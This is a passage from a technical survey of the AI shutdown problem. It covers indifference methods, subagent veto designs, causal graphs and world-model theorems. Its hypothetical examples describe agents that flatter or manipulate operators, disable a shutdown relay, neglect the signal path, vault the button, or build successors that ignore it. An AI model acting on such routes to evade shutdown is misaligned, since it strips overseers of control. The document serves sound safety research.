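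The agent also has to recognise what shutdown includes. If R_S overlooks a subagent, the agent loses nothing by leaving that subagent running. Carey and Everitt point out that shutdown is easy to define for a simple machine, but much harder for a system that has handed its work to others or that people cannot safely switch off all at once.

Both propositions make nearly the same assumption about vigilance, which Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption, and neither algorithm does anything to make it true. Indifference gives the agent no reason to mislead people about the button, and the propositions assume that people will then know when to press it.

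### Manipulation with no interest in the button

Carey and Everitt's Example 25 breaks this assumption. An operator is equally likely to want the agent on or off. The operator presses the button exactly when they want the agent off, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they sometimes fail to press it when they should. The equations in Carey's thesis give the agent a bonus γ for the manipulative act itself. The chatbot, for example, might flatter its user because flattery prolongs today's conversation, and the flattery might also make the user less willing to end it.

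Suppose running is worth 1 to the agent when the button is not pressed, and the bonus for manipulating, γ, is 0.1. Under do(button = not pressed), manipulating earns 1.1 and leaving the operator alone earns 1. Under do(button = pressed), the agent shuts down and gets the same shutdown reward whether or not it manipulates. The causally indifferent agent therefore manipulates. The utility-indifferent agent does too, because manipulating raises its expected normal reward given no press. Both agents shut down whenever somebody presses the button, but would manipulate for any bonus above zero.

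According to Carey and Everitt, the operator's expected utility is then −1/4, which is worse than having no agent. This result follows, for example, if the operator wants the agent on half the time, the agent is worth 1.5 to an operator who wants it on and −4 to one who wants it off, and manipulation prevents half of the presses that should happen. Without manipulation, the operator expects 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. With it, an unwanted agent keeps running in a quarter of all cases, so the expected utility falls to 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25.

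The diagram has two paths from manipulation to reward, one through the button and one direct. Indifference cuts the path through the button, but the agent still receives the bonus through the direct path. In the real world, manipulation still affects the operator's decision, so it works even though the agent gets no credit for its effect on the button. Making k larger does not help, because the agent already obeys every press. An ordinary reward maximiser would at least count the effect on the button, and might behave honestly if it expected manipulation to provoke a press. Indifference removes this reason for honesty along with the harmful incentives.

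To guarantee vigilance, Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. It finds a policy that meets these constraints if one exists. But the definitions of vigilance and caution contain U, so the algorithm requires a specification of what the human values. Anyone who had one could build an agent to maximise U directly, and people want a shutdown button largely because designers may get U wrong. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents trained to explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lies from an agent's internal workings. They expect some of these to be insufficient, since their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

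*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. It presents a method for altering any goal so that an agent will accept shutdown. The method handles obedience, but relies on the designers' original goal to keep people informed and make shutdown harmless.

### Two subagents with vetoes

Causal indifference adds together the agent's prospects in two imagined worlds. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell assign each world to a separate subagent. Both subagents are parts of one AI, unlike the external subagents an agent might build. Wentworth and Lorell studied almost the same two-step problem as Soares and colleagues, and wanted an agent that leaves the button alone, responds to it, and builds only successors that do the same.

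One subagent (the worker) maximises the normal utility under do(button = not pressed). The other (the stopper) maximises the shutdown utility under do(button = pressed). Both know what the AI has observed. At each step they must agree on an action, and if either vetoes, the AI takes a default action that the designers chose. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents can negotiate and make binding contracts, and that the default is not the best outcome for either.

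Their argument begins with the second step. The worker is certain that the button will not be pressed, so it can promise the stopper full control after a press without giving up anything it values. The stopper can promise the worker full control if the button is not pressed, also without giving up anything it values. As intended, the stopper then has complete control of the AI if humans press the button, and the worker has it if they don't.

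At the first step, any action the two subagents agree on must be at least as good as the default for both. Suppose the default is to do nothing, which is worth 0 to the worker and −1 to the stopper, perhaps because some equipment is already running and needs an orderly shutdown. In the construction example, the stopper values the disobedient machinery at −1,000 and vetoes it. If the obedient machinery comes with an orderly shutdown and is worth 9.99 to the worker and 0 to the stopper, both accept it. This is stricter than causal indifference, where a large enough gain in normal reward can outweigh a loss after a press.

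Wentworth and Lorell's last claim is that neither subagent will try to influence the button, because in both planning models nothing the AI does affects it. They were least confident of this claim. An outside party with an ordinary causal model might offer the AI bets that give it a reason to interfere.

Everitt, commenting as tom4everitt, noted that the proposal is closely related to Taylor's causal indifference and to his work with Carey. The connection is closer if the subagents bargain efficiently. A reply suggested that the pair should then behave much like a single utility maximiser, whose apparent probability of a press mostly reflects the two subagents' bargaining power. In Taylor's objective, the designers chose the weight q on the world with no press, whereas here negotiation would set that weight, with the vetoes as a further limit.

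Negotiation can fail if doing nothing is already the stopper's favourite outcome, because the stopper can then veto everything and the AI will never work. One commenter suggested adding an action that does nothing except give the stopper an extra point. The worker could then offer, for example, a small chance of taking that action in return for permission to work the rest of the time. Another commenter thought that finding a good default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem. A subagent could also threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share, or try to disable its rival before the button is pressed. Wentworth and Lorell assume that neither subagent escapes the negotiation to act independently, and list this among the problems they have not solved.

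### The lottery

One commenter argued that the subagents would agree to manipulate the button after all. Suppose someone has entered the AI in a lottery, and winning would bring it many paperclips and make it harder to shut down. The commenter reduced this to three equally likely cases:

| Case | Value to the worker | Value to the stopper |
|---|---|---|
| Humans press the button | 0 | 0 |
| Humans do not press the button | 0 | 0 |
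| The AI wins and controls the button | 6 | −6 |

If the AI presses the button when it wins, the only case without a press is worth 0 to the worker. The two cases with a press are worth 0 and −6 to the stopper, so it expects −3. If the AI instead keeps the button unpressed when it wins, the two cases without a press are worth 0 and 6 to the worker, so it expects 3, and the stopper expects 0. Both subagents therefore gain 3 by agreeing to keep the button unpressed after a win.

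These calculations condition on the state of the button. Under an intervention, the AI still has a one in three chance of winning, whatever it plans to do with the button afterwards. The worker expects 6/3 = 2 and the stopper expects −6/3 = −2 under either plan, so neither gains from manipulation. When someone pointed this out in a reply, the commenter agreed that the example had assumed ordinary conditioning.

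The example does show that vetoes alone would not be enough, because two subagents that conditioned on the button would trade control of it, each arranging for its bad outcomes to happen in the other's world. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a similar trick by an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it ranks neither above the other. The agent manipulates the button to improve the mixture of outcomes within one kind, without any overall shift from one kind to the other. In Wentworth and Lorell's design, the interventions rule out such trades and the vetoes deal with successors.

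The same commenter then raised another objection, which interventions do not answer. Both subagents plan as if the button will set itself, so they don't care whether humans can reach it, but they care a great deal about knowing its state. They might therefore lock it in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could press it. Wentworth and Lorell had already acknowledged that the AI would not protect the button or its operators, and would not mind if its work happened to kill the operators.

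Example 25 is also a problem for this design. The worker gains the bonus by manipulating the operator. The stopper expects the button to be pressed anyway, so it loses nothing and has no reason to object. The stopper protects the AI's ability to shut down after a press, but neither subagent represents a well-informed operator in the negotiation.

### Bad bets and mistaken beliefs

Another commenter pointed out that the AI would bet heavily on the button being independent of the humans who press it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humans will push the button, and a push always works. Someone offers the AI a bet that costs 1 and pays 21 if humans push the button but it stays unpressed. The worker values this at 0.1 × 21 − 1 = 1.1 and accepts, although the bet can never pay out. If the stopper doesn't care about money, it has no reason to veto. Taylor had found the same weakness in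 causal indifference in 2016.

A reply accepted the point but argued that it wasn't fatal, since an agent that accepts shutdown may have to be inefficient in some ways. It suggested adding a third subagent that uses the unaltered model and whose only goal is to make money in the AI's internal betting market. This trader would correct the AI's odds. But that model includes the arrow from the AI's actions to the button, so the trader might bring back the incentive to influence the button. The reply gave no good argument either way on whether this would happen.

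The commenter also objected that each subagent must be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown. This false belief might be hard to maintain and might spread to their other beliefs. This was conceded in the reply. Another worry was about long-term investments. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and brings in 10 at every later step, while the default brings in nothing. The stopper is certain that the AI will shut down before any returns arrive, so it counts only the cost and vetoes the investment. The reply was that the stopper has its own utility function, which need not include the worker's costs. That is right if the stopper cares only about an orderly shutdown, but the veto would return if the designers also made it care about resources spent beforehand.

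How serious the mistake is depends on whether the subagents believe it. Another reply noted that any agent that uses interventions to choose its actions is planning with an altered model, which it need not believe. The worker could predict accurately that the operators are about to press the button and still choose its action under do(button = not pressed), much as Holtman's agent plans in a different world from the one it predicts. This removes the worry about false beliefs spreading, but the worker would still make bad bets because it evaluates them in the planning model.

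One commenter nevertheless said that one of the central remaining problems was how to build an agent that does not override false beliefs fixed in advance. In the formal model, the worker has no reason to override them. It would evaluate a switch to an accurate model of the button under do(button = not pressed), where the accurate model looks wrong and would lead to needless preparations for a press. This protection holds only while the worker makes every choice under that intervention, including choices about how to reason. A learned system might use the altered model for its official plans and an accurate one elsewhere, and the proposal does not prevent this.

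### More than one chance to press the button

The basic proposal allows for only one button press. A commenter described how it could fail in a longer problem. Each subagent is sure that it will win, so they agree to build a successor that checks the button once, in the first round, and then permanently serves whichever of them was right. Nobody is likely to press the button that early, so the successor serves the worker subagent from then on and eventually destroys the button as an obstacle.

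Wentworth and Lorell's extension has one subagent for each time at which the button could first be pressed and one for the case where nobody ever presses it, so with ten rounds the AI needs eleven subagents. The subagent that expects the first press in round 2 would veto this successor, because the successor would ignore that press.

They hoped to extend the idea from shutdown to other instructions, with one subagent for each possible sequence. The number of subagents would then grow much faster, since ten yes-or-no instructions have 1,024 possible sequences. If each of those subagents had an independent 1 per cent chance of vetoing a plan, the chance of at least one veto would be above 99.99 per cent. Another commenter replied that subagents expecting a press at nearly the same time would want nearly the same things, so their vetoes would not be independent. This makes the design more plausible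 for a single button than for detailed control.

The subagents' contracts depend on a shared understanding of what counts as a button press, however many subagents there are. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to make the subagents agree on this with one another and with the operators, and how to maintain that agreement as the subagents learn more about the world.

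## 2021 to 2026: who draws the graph

Agreement on what counts as a button press matters to every design that cuts a causal path, because someone has to choose the variables before anyone can cut an arrow between them. The designer may choose them, or an analyst who experiments on the system. The agent may also learn its own graph, and an observer might then try to infer that graph from the agent's choices.

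### Swords, maces and missing arrows

A designer who draws the graph must know which other variables change along with the protected one. Armstrong and Gorman illustrate this in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) with a program that picks opponents for new players of a mobile game and tries to maximise what they spend. The program can match a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive, the designers score the program on what the player would have spent with their original ranking of the weapons. Carey, Langlois and colleagues had proposed this method for recommender systems.

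The method works if the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Losing to either teaches the player how to use a sword, and only the ranking differs. With the original ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so the program gains nothing by showing off the more expensive one.

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a mace. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces but also learns how to fight with one, so the player's knowledge and ranking of weapons change together. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20. Two models of the player fit all the program's data.

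| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Spending if ranking decides | Spending if knowledge decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | swords | original | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | maces | favours the mace | 20 | 20 |
| Mace, with the original ranking put back | maces | original | 5 | 20 |

No real player is ever in the situation in the last row, so the data cannot show which model is right. If the program has learned the model in which knowledge decides, it still expects 20 from the mace and keeps using the trick. A few unusual players might supply the missing data, but they could be unrepresentative of the rest. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then base its treatment of every player on the artist.

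They trace the problem to the phrase "everything else being equal". Like a partial derivative, the phrase has meaning only once we know which other variables stay fixed.

Holtman replied by redrawing the example with two arrows that Armstrong and Gorman had left out. One joins the player's knowledge to their ranking, which makes the correlation explicit. The other runs directly from the choice of opponent to spending. Leaving out this second arrow implies that an opponent can affect spending only through knowledge and ranking. That is false if, for example, the opponent is sure to win and takes all the player's possessions, since the player then has to buy replacements.

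Once the direct arrow is restored, the program still has other ways to raise spending, whether the designer protects the ranking alone or both the ranking and knowledge. The designer could keep splitting variables out of the direct arrow and protecting each one. Each step would make the program worse at raising spending, and Holtman notes that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

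Everitt agreed in the same discussion that side effects on a protected variable are a particular concern if the variable is correlated with utility. He and his co-authors had changed their term from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish such side effects from an agent's goals. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than a side effect, because the program can learn to behave just as if it were aiming at the ranking. The mace example supports Armstrong. The proof that the program has no incentive over the ranking still holds in the model where knowledge decides, but only because the ranking doesn't affect spending in that model.

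A shutdown graph has the same weakness wherever two variables always change together. In the first section's diagram, the relay carries a signal exactly when somebody presses the button. Suppose the designers reset the button to its default value but leave the relay as the agent's action made it. If the learned model attributes the loss of power to the relay, it will still predict that blocking the button keeps the agent running. An arrow from button to relay solves this, because the relay then follows the button's default value.

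Holtman also described a case where the cut works well. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click any post about cats with probability 0.5. They click a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them click every later panda post. Five panda posts earn 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. A program that ignores its influence on opinions calculates only about 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats.

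This requires a good model of the user's original opinions. Holtman doubted that a real site could build one from a single user's clicks. The site would have to pool clicks from many users, which would make it harder to tell users' original opinions from those the site had influenced.

### Finding the graph by experiment

An analyst can test a graph instead of assuming it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Its simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with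 probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it goes left instead.

Kenton and colleagues add a second variable, called a mechanism, for each ordinary one. The mechanism specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. Here the mechanisms are the chance of slipping, the rule for placing the cheese and the mouse's own decision rule. The analyst then proceeds in three steps:

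1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow into a decision rule, check whether the rule still responds after the analyst has cut the other variable off from everything downstream of it. Also check that the response stops when the decision itself has no effects.
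3. Where an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a utility and the one at its end a decision.

The mouse adapts to a change in the ice only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is a means. Getting the cheese passes both checks, so it is the utility.

The procedure provably recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and always break ties the same way. Only decision rules may adapt to these changes. The analyst must be able to make any variable follow any deterministic function of its causes. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form a separate connected group in the graph.

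The system must also have a chance to adapt to each change. A thermostat does not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most trained policies the same way, since a policy that has finished learning no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different policy had it included the change.

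For a shutdown button, the analyst would change how the button responds to the agent's behaviour, retrain the agent and compare the two policies. If they differ, the agent may be trying to influence the button. But the designers' choice of default can cause a false positive. An agent that prepares for presses at the rate expected under a trusted policy will also behave differently if the change alters that rate, even if it has no reason to influence the button.

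Everitt and colleagues had earlier concluded from a diagram that a recommender scored on predicted clicks has no incentive to influence its users' opinions. Using the same method, Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found that the diagram has two readings. If engineers train the click predictor on past users, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictor, and so the recommender's policy. The recommender then adapts to its own influence on people, which is the mark of directed influence. If the engineers obtain predictions in a way that excludes this influence, as Farquhar and colleagues specify, the recommender does not adapt to it.

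Both readings have the same variables and arrows, but the recommender is safe under only one of them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a graph supports inferences about incentives only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. Designers who estimate a button's default from an agent's logs would break this condition. If the agent soothes its operators in one round of training, they will press the button less often, which will lower the default estimated for the next round.

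Misidentifying the agents in a system can also hide an incentive. Many learning systems have a critic, which predicts the reward of each action, and an actor, which chooses actions using those predictions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that influence diagrams are a reliable guide to incentives, and used such a system as his example. One seemingly reasonable diagram of it treats only the critic as an agent, with the accuracy of its predictions as its utility. The path criterion then shows no incentive to influence the world or the reward, although the system as a whole clearly tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues trace the error to the diagram, since their procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as agents. The incentive appears in the corrected graph, and also in a coarser one that treats the two as a single agent.

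But the procedure wrongly merges two agents into one when they share a utility. If an operator and a robot want exactly the same thing, it would attribute the operator's decision to press the button and the robot's actions to a single agent.

The analyst also has to choose the variables before the procedure begins, and this choice affects the labels. If the true utility is missing from the list, the procedure labels the causes of that utility as utilities instead. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that the analyst knows how to measure and set, and making sure that no value of one variable rules out a value of another by definition. By this standard, "the operator is worried" is a poor variable until someone can say how to measure worry and how to change it without changing anything else.

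Everitt, commenting online as tom4everitt, compared a set of variables to a reference frame. Once observers agree on how to measure and set each variable, causal relations are objective, since anyone who performs the same experiment will get the same distribution of results. But a person and a sensor that detect a purple cube in different ways are measuring two different variables. Everitt thought this was usually harmless in practice but might be a problem with a superintelligent system. He pointed out that causal models, like natural language, do not solve the general problem of what a term refers to. Designers of a shutdown button cannot ignore this problem, because they may check for a press by looking at the button while the agent checks the voltage in a wire.

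### What a capable agent must have learned

If a capable agent has to learn a causal model anyway, the designers might be able to use that model instead of drawing their own. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that certain agents must learn one. Their agent makes a single decision after observing part of its environment. Researchers change the environment by fixing, shifting or flipping the value of any variable, or by choosing at random among several such changes, and tell the agent which change they made. If the agent always decides optimally, then for all but a negligible set of finely balanced problems, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences utility.

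An example illustrates the idea behind the proof. An agent has to guess whether operators will press a button, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers switch on a warning lamp and tell the agent that, with probability *q*, they have jammed the button so that nobody can press it. If the operators press a working button with probability *θ* when the lamp is on, the overall chance of a press is (1 − *q*)*θ*. The best guess changes from "pressed" to "not pressed" when this chance falls below one half. If the agent changes its guess at *q* = 1/3 with the lamp on and at *q* = 1/6 with the lamp off, the probability of pressing a working button is 0.75 with the lamp on and 0.6 with it off, so the lamp affects whether the operators press the button.

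Real agents make mistakes, which Richens and Everitt measure by regret, the expected utility an agent loses compared with an optimal one. They prove that when regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. They also show that a good approximate causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions after such changes.

"Approximate" means that the recovered graph may lack some arrows. In the lamp example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 may change its guess when the chance of a press is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. From its choices, the researchers can infer that *θ* is between 0.675 and 0.825 with the lamp on and between 0.54 and 0.66 with it off. These ranges do not overlap, so the researchers can still detect the arrow. If the true value with the lamp off were 0.7 and the agent changed its guess at *q* = 2/7, the second range would be 0.63 to 0.77.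 It would overlap the first, and the researchers could not tell whether the lamp mattered.

The theorem does not yet cover an agent that can block its shutdown button. It assumes that the agent's decision does not affect utility through the environment, as when an agent only makes predictions, but here there is a path from action through button to utility. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also requires the agent to make good decisions after changes to every environmental variable, including ones it cannot see.

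Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do study agents that act on their environment. They assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and rules that never change. The agent can pursue sequences of up to *n* subgoals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. To extract its model, an algorithm repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its actions show which goal it has the better chance of achieving. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

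√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For an agent that can pursue 101 subgoals with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *P* is 0.5. When *P* is 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than *P* itself. If an ordinary action provokes a button press one time in a hundred, the extracted model's estimate of that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 2.5 per cent and still satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can meet their standard without learning every rare transition, and presses of a shutdown button are likely to be rare.

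Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need not learn these probabilities. The authors prove that such an agent can behave optimally whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can extract even a partial model from its policy.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered accurate models on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially visible environments and less general agents.

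The algorithm in the 2025 theorem recovers the true rules of the environment because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in reality. Richens and colleagues add that if the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model. This second version suits deliberately altered planning models such as Holtman's. Holtman's agent fails in reality at any goal that requires work after a button press, but it can still achieve such goals in its planning world, so its choices would reveal that world rather than the real one.

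### The agent's variables and the designer's

In each of these theorems, researchers choose the variables or states before they extract anything. The theorems prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the relations among them, but not that the agent uses those variables or states in its own calculations. Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether or how the agent uses its world model to plan.

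This matters when designers want to cut a path inside a model that the agent has learned. Suppose that, throughout training, a hand on the button, a voltage in the wire and the agent stopping work always occur together. The agent could represent all three with one internal feature, or track only the voltage, and still predict its training environment perfectly. But an instruction to ignore effects "through the button" would then mean different things to the agent and its designers, as it could in the 2015 example of the deal that depended on either the push or the signal.

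Even if the agent's graph has the same variables as the designers' graph, it may lack the arrow that the designers want to cut. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing the direction of influence between two variables that change in the same time step. If the button and the relay change in the same step, the agent needs only the joint probability of their next values, not which one drives the other. An agent does need to know the direction if it has to cope with separate interventions on the button and the relay.

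Research on the internal workings of neural networks offers some encouragement. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. But those researchers already knew that the game has a board and what each square can contain, and nobody has a comparable description of an operator's trust in an agent. When researchers train a separate program to read such features out of a network, it can also be unclear whether the representation was in the network, in the program or partly in both.

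Some of these differences are easy to miss because researchers use the term "world model" in several ways. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes three: a predictor of what happens next, a representation that compresses observations into useful variables, and a causal model that supports reasoning about interventions. It notes that the learned states of a successful system such as Dreamer need not have any causal or everyday meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. An agent could therefore have an excellent world model with no separate variable for its shutdown button.

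*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the 2024 theorem, that generally intelligent agents can understand methods such as path-specific objectives. This is plausible for an agent that copes well with interventions on the variables named in the objective. But understanding the objective would not by itself make the agent pursue it, and designers would still need to find the corresponding variables inside the agent before they could cut anything there.

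### Inferring the model from choices

Designers who cannot read an agent's model directly might infer it from behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well an observer with unlimited data from the training environment can predict what an agent will do after an intervention. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment.

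Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for five equally common types of patient. Two of the types have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both, and treatment 0 works for only one. Which treatment will the AI choose for people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at the high value?

The two types already observed with high blood pressure contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1. Nobody has seen the other three with high blood pressure. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, which adds 0.6, or the reverse, which subtracts 0.6. Its estimate of the advantage can therefore lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the data. In one, treatment 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time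 after the intervention and treatment 0 20 per cent. In the other, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent.

The authors prove that these bounds are the best possible without further assumptions. The bounds widen if the AI's beliefs are only roughly accurate. Allowing a discrepancy of 0.1 between its beliefs and the observed frequencies lowers the worst case from −0.4 to −0.55 for treatment 1 and from −0.8 to −0.88 for treatment 0. The bounds also widen if the AI has learned a goal that merely resembles the intended one.

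A shutdown button is a hard case for this method. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent observes nothing before it acts, and operators press the button in 2 per cent of training episodes whichever of two actions it takes. An observer wants to know which action the agent prefers under do(button = pressed), one of the two worlds in which a causally indifferent agent plans. The episodes with a press contribute at most 0.02 to the difference in expected utility between the actions. The agent's beliefs about what a press would have done in the other 98 per cent could shift that difference by up to 0.98 either way. By the same calculation, the observer can't rule out either action unless operators press the button in more than half of all episodes.

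Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds tighten if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has intervened on some of the relevant variables. Knowing part of the causal structure, such as where hidden common causes can and cannot be, also helps, but somebody has to supply that part of the graph. If the agent learns only that a variable now works differently, and not how, as when an operator tells it "we have changed the button" and gives no details, an observer cannot use its behaviour in the old environment to rule out any behaviour in the new one.

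Economists and philosophers have long inferred beliefs from preferences, and Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, extend this to causal beliefs. They suppose that an observer knows how an agent ranks every intervention on a fixed list of variables, including conditional interventions such as "if the lamp is on, block the button". If the ranking satisfies five axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility in some causal model. One axiom requires that setting a variable to the value it already has changes no other variable. Another rules out circular influence.

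Halpern and Piermont identify the agent's equations from cases of indifference. If an agent is indifferent between blocking the button and blocking the button while also setting the relay to carry nothing, this suggests that it believes the relay will carry nothing once the button is blocked. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) uses different axioms, which hold if and only if there is a unique causal graph behind the agent's preferences.

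An observer would struggle to learn such a ranking in practice, because it includes interventions the agent could never carry out. The observer must also choose the variables, as in every other method. An agent can also behave as if it had a causal model without having learned anything about the world. Richens and colleagues point out that representation theorems of this general kind can assign a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

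Halpern and Piermont's method is also limited because the agent's choices determine a unique model only if, for every intervention, exactly one value of each remaining variable passes the indifference test. This condition fails when the agent values two different outcomes equally. Suppose compensation has made an agent value an outcome equally whether or not somebody has pressed the button. The agent will then be indifferent between pleading with the operators, pleading while an intervention presses the button, and pleading while an intervention keeps the button unpressed. The observer cannot tell from these preferences whether the agent believes pleading prevents a press.

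## What happens when the agent's model differs from the designer's

Designers can work out how much a difference between an agent's graph and theirs would matter, even if nobody can recover the agent's graph from its choices. They can give the two graphs different arrows or variables and compare the scores the same action gets under each. The next three examples do this with made-up figures.

### A missing arrow

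Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 if it keeps running and 0 if somebody stops it. The agent can disable the relay that carries the button's signal, which subtracts 1 from that value. The designers use a path-specific objective that cuts only the arrow from action to button and assumes a 30 per cent chance of a press whatever the agent does. They think the relay is out of reach in a locked cabinet, so their graph has no arrow from action to relay. The agent's graph includes that arrow because it has found a way to switch the relay off through the maintenance software.

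| Action | Score on the designers' graph | Score on the agent's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the relay alone | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Disable the relay | 7 − 1 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The designers expect the agent to leave the relay alone, but the agent disables it. Nobody has misapplied the objective, and the agent has no incentive to influence the button on either the designers' graph or its own.

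The agent gains by disabling the relay whenever the assumed chance of a button press is above 10 per cent. If the default were "not pressed", as in utility indifference, leaving the relay alone would score 10 and disabling it would score 9. That agent wouldn't sabotage the relay, but it wouldn't give up any utility to maintain it either.

Causal indifference fixes this example with its separate shutdown reward under do(button = pressed). Suppose that reward is −20 if the agent is still running and 0 if it has stopped. Then leaving the relay alone scores 10 + 0 = 10, and disabling it scores 9 − 20 = −11.

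The original motive for disabling the relay is gone even without the penalty. Running after a press no longer earns anything, so disabling the relay would score only 9. The penalty matters if disabling the relay has some other use. If doing so freed a power line worth 5 to the task, disabling would score 14 without the penalty and −6 with it.

The repair works because the agent's graph contains the arrow to the relay. Suppose the arrow exists but the agent doesn't know about it. The agent can save 0.5 by removing a cable that it thinks is spare but that feeds the relay. On its graph, removing the cable scores 10.5 and leaving it scores 10, however large the penalty, because the agent predicts that a press would still stop it. Carey and Everitt's proof that causal indifference can produce full obedience uses one model for both the world and the agent's expectations, so it doesn't cover an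 agent that is wrong about the wiring.

### The button and the received signal

Now suppose the relay fails unless the agent maintains it, and maintaining it reduces the agent's reward by 1. The designers and the agent agree about the wiring and the rewards, and both use causal indifference with the same penalty of 20. Their only difference is that the designers take "the button" to mean the physical button, while the agent takes it to mean the signal that arrives at its receiver.

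| Action | Intervening on the physical button | Intervening on the received signal |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the relay | 9 + 0 = 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Neglect the relay | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

If the intervention presses the physical button, an agent that has neglected the relay keeps running and loses 20. If the intervention instead sets the received signal, the agent stops whether or not the relay works, so it would lose 1 by maintaining the relay and gain nothing. In this second case, the agent therefore neglects the relay. It would pass any test in which engineers fed the signal straight into the receiver, but it would keep running when a person pressed the real button.

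An intervention gives the agent a reason to look after whatever lies between the chosen variable and the shutdown, but not what comes before that variable. This favours intervening early in the chain. Carey and Everitt intervene on the human's request, and note that an obedient agent must then ensure that the request leads to shutdown. Designers could go back further and intervene on the operators' wish to stop the agent, which would give it a reason to keep the button within their reach. But a wish is harder to define and measure than a button, so the agent and the designers could more easily disagree about it. An early intervention also leaves more equipment between the chosen variable and the shutdown for the agent to sabotage, so it is safe only if the agent gains nothing by continuing to run after the button is pressed.

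The same choice came up in the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's design, in which one subagent plans as if the button will be pressed and the other as if it won't. A commenter argued that if the subagents are certain about the button but not about the signal that reports it, they may want to manipulate the signal. If the designers make the signal the protected variable instead, the subagents will be certain that it always arrives, so when they copy themselves, they will leave out the part that transmits it, and pressing the button will have no effect on the copies.

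Wentworth replied that the design is supposed to allow copying, as long as the copies respect the shutdown signal. He added that both subagents want the signal to be accurate. Each plans as if the real button will put it in control, so a false reading can only take that control away. If control is worth 10 to a subagent and the receiver is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the subagent would accept a loss of up to 0.5 to correct the fault.

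This is a good answer if the interventions set the physical button. It doesn't help if they set the signal, because a subagent that treats the signal as fixed from outside gains nothing by making it match the button. It would leave out the transmitter for the same reason the agent above neglected the relay.

### An overseer who forecasts the policy

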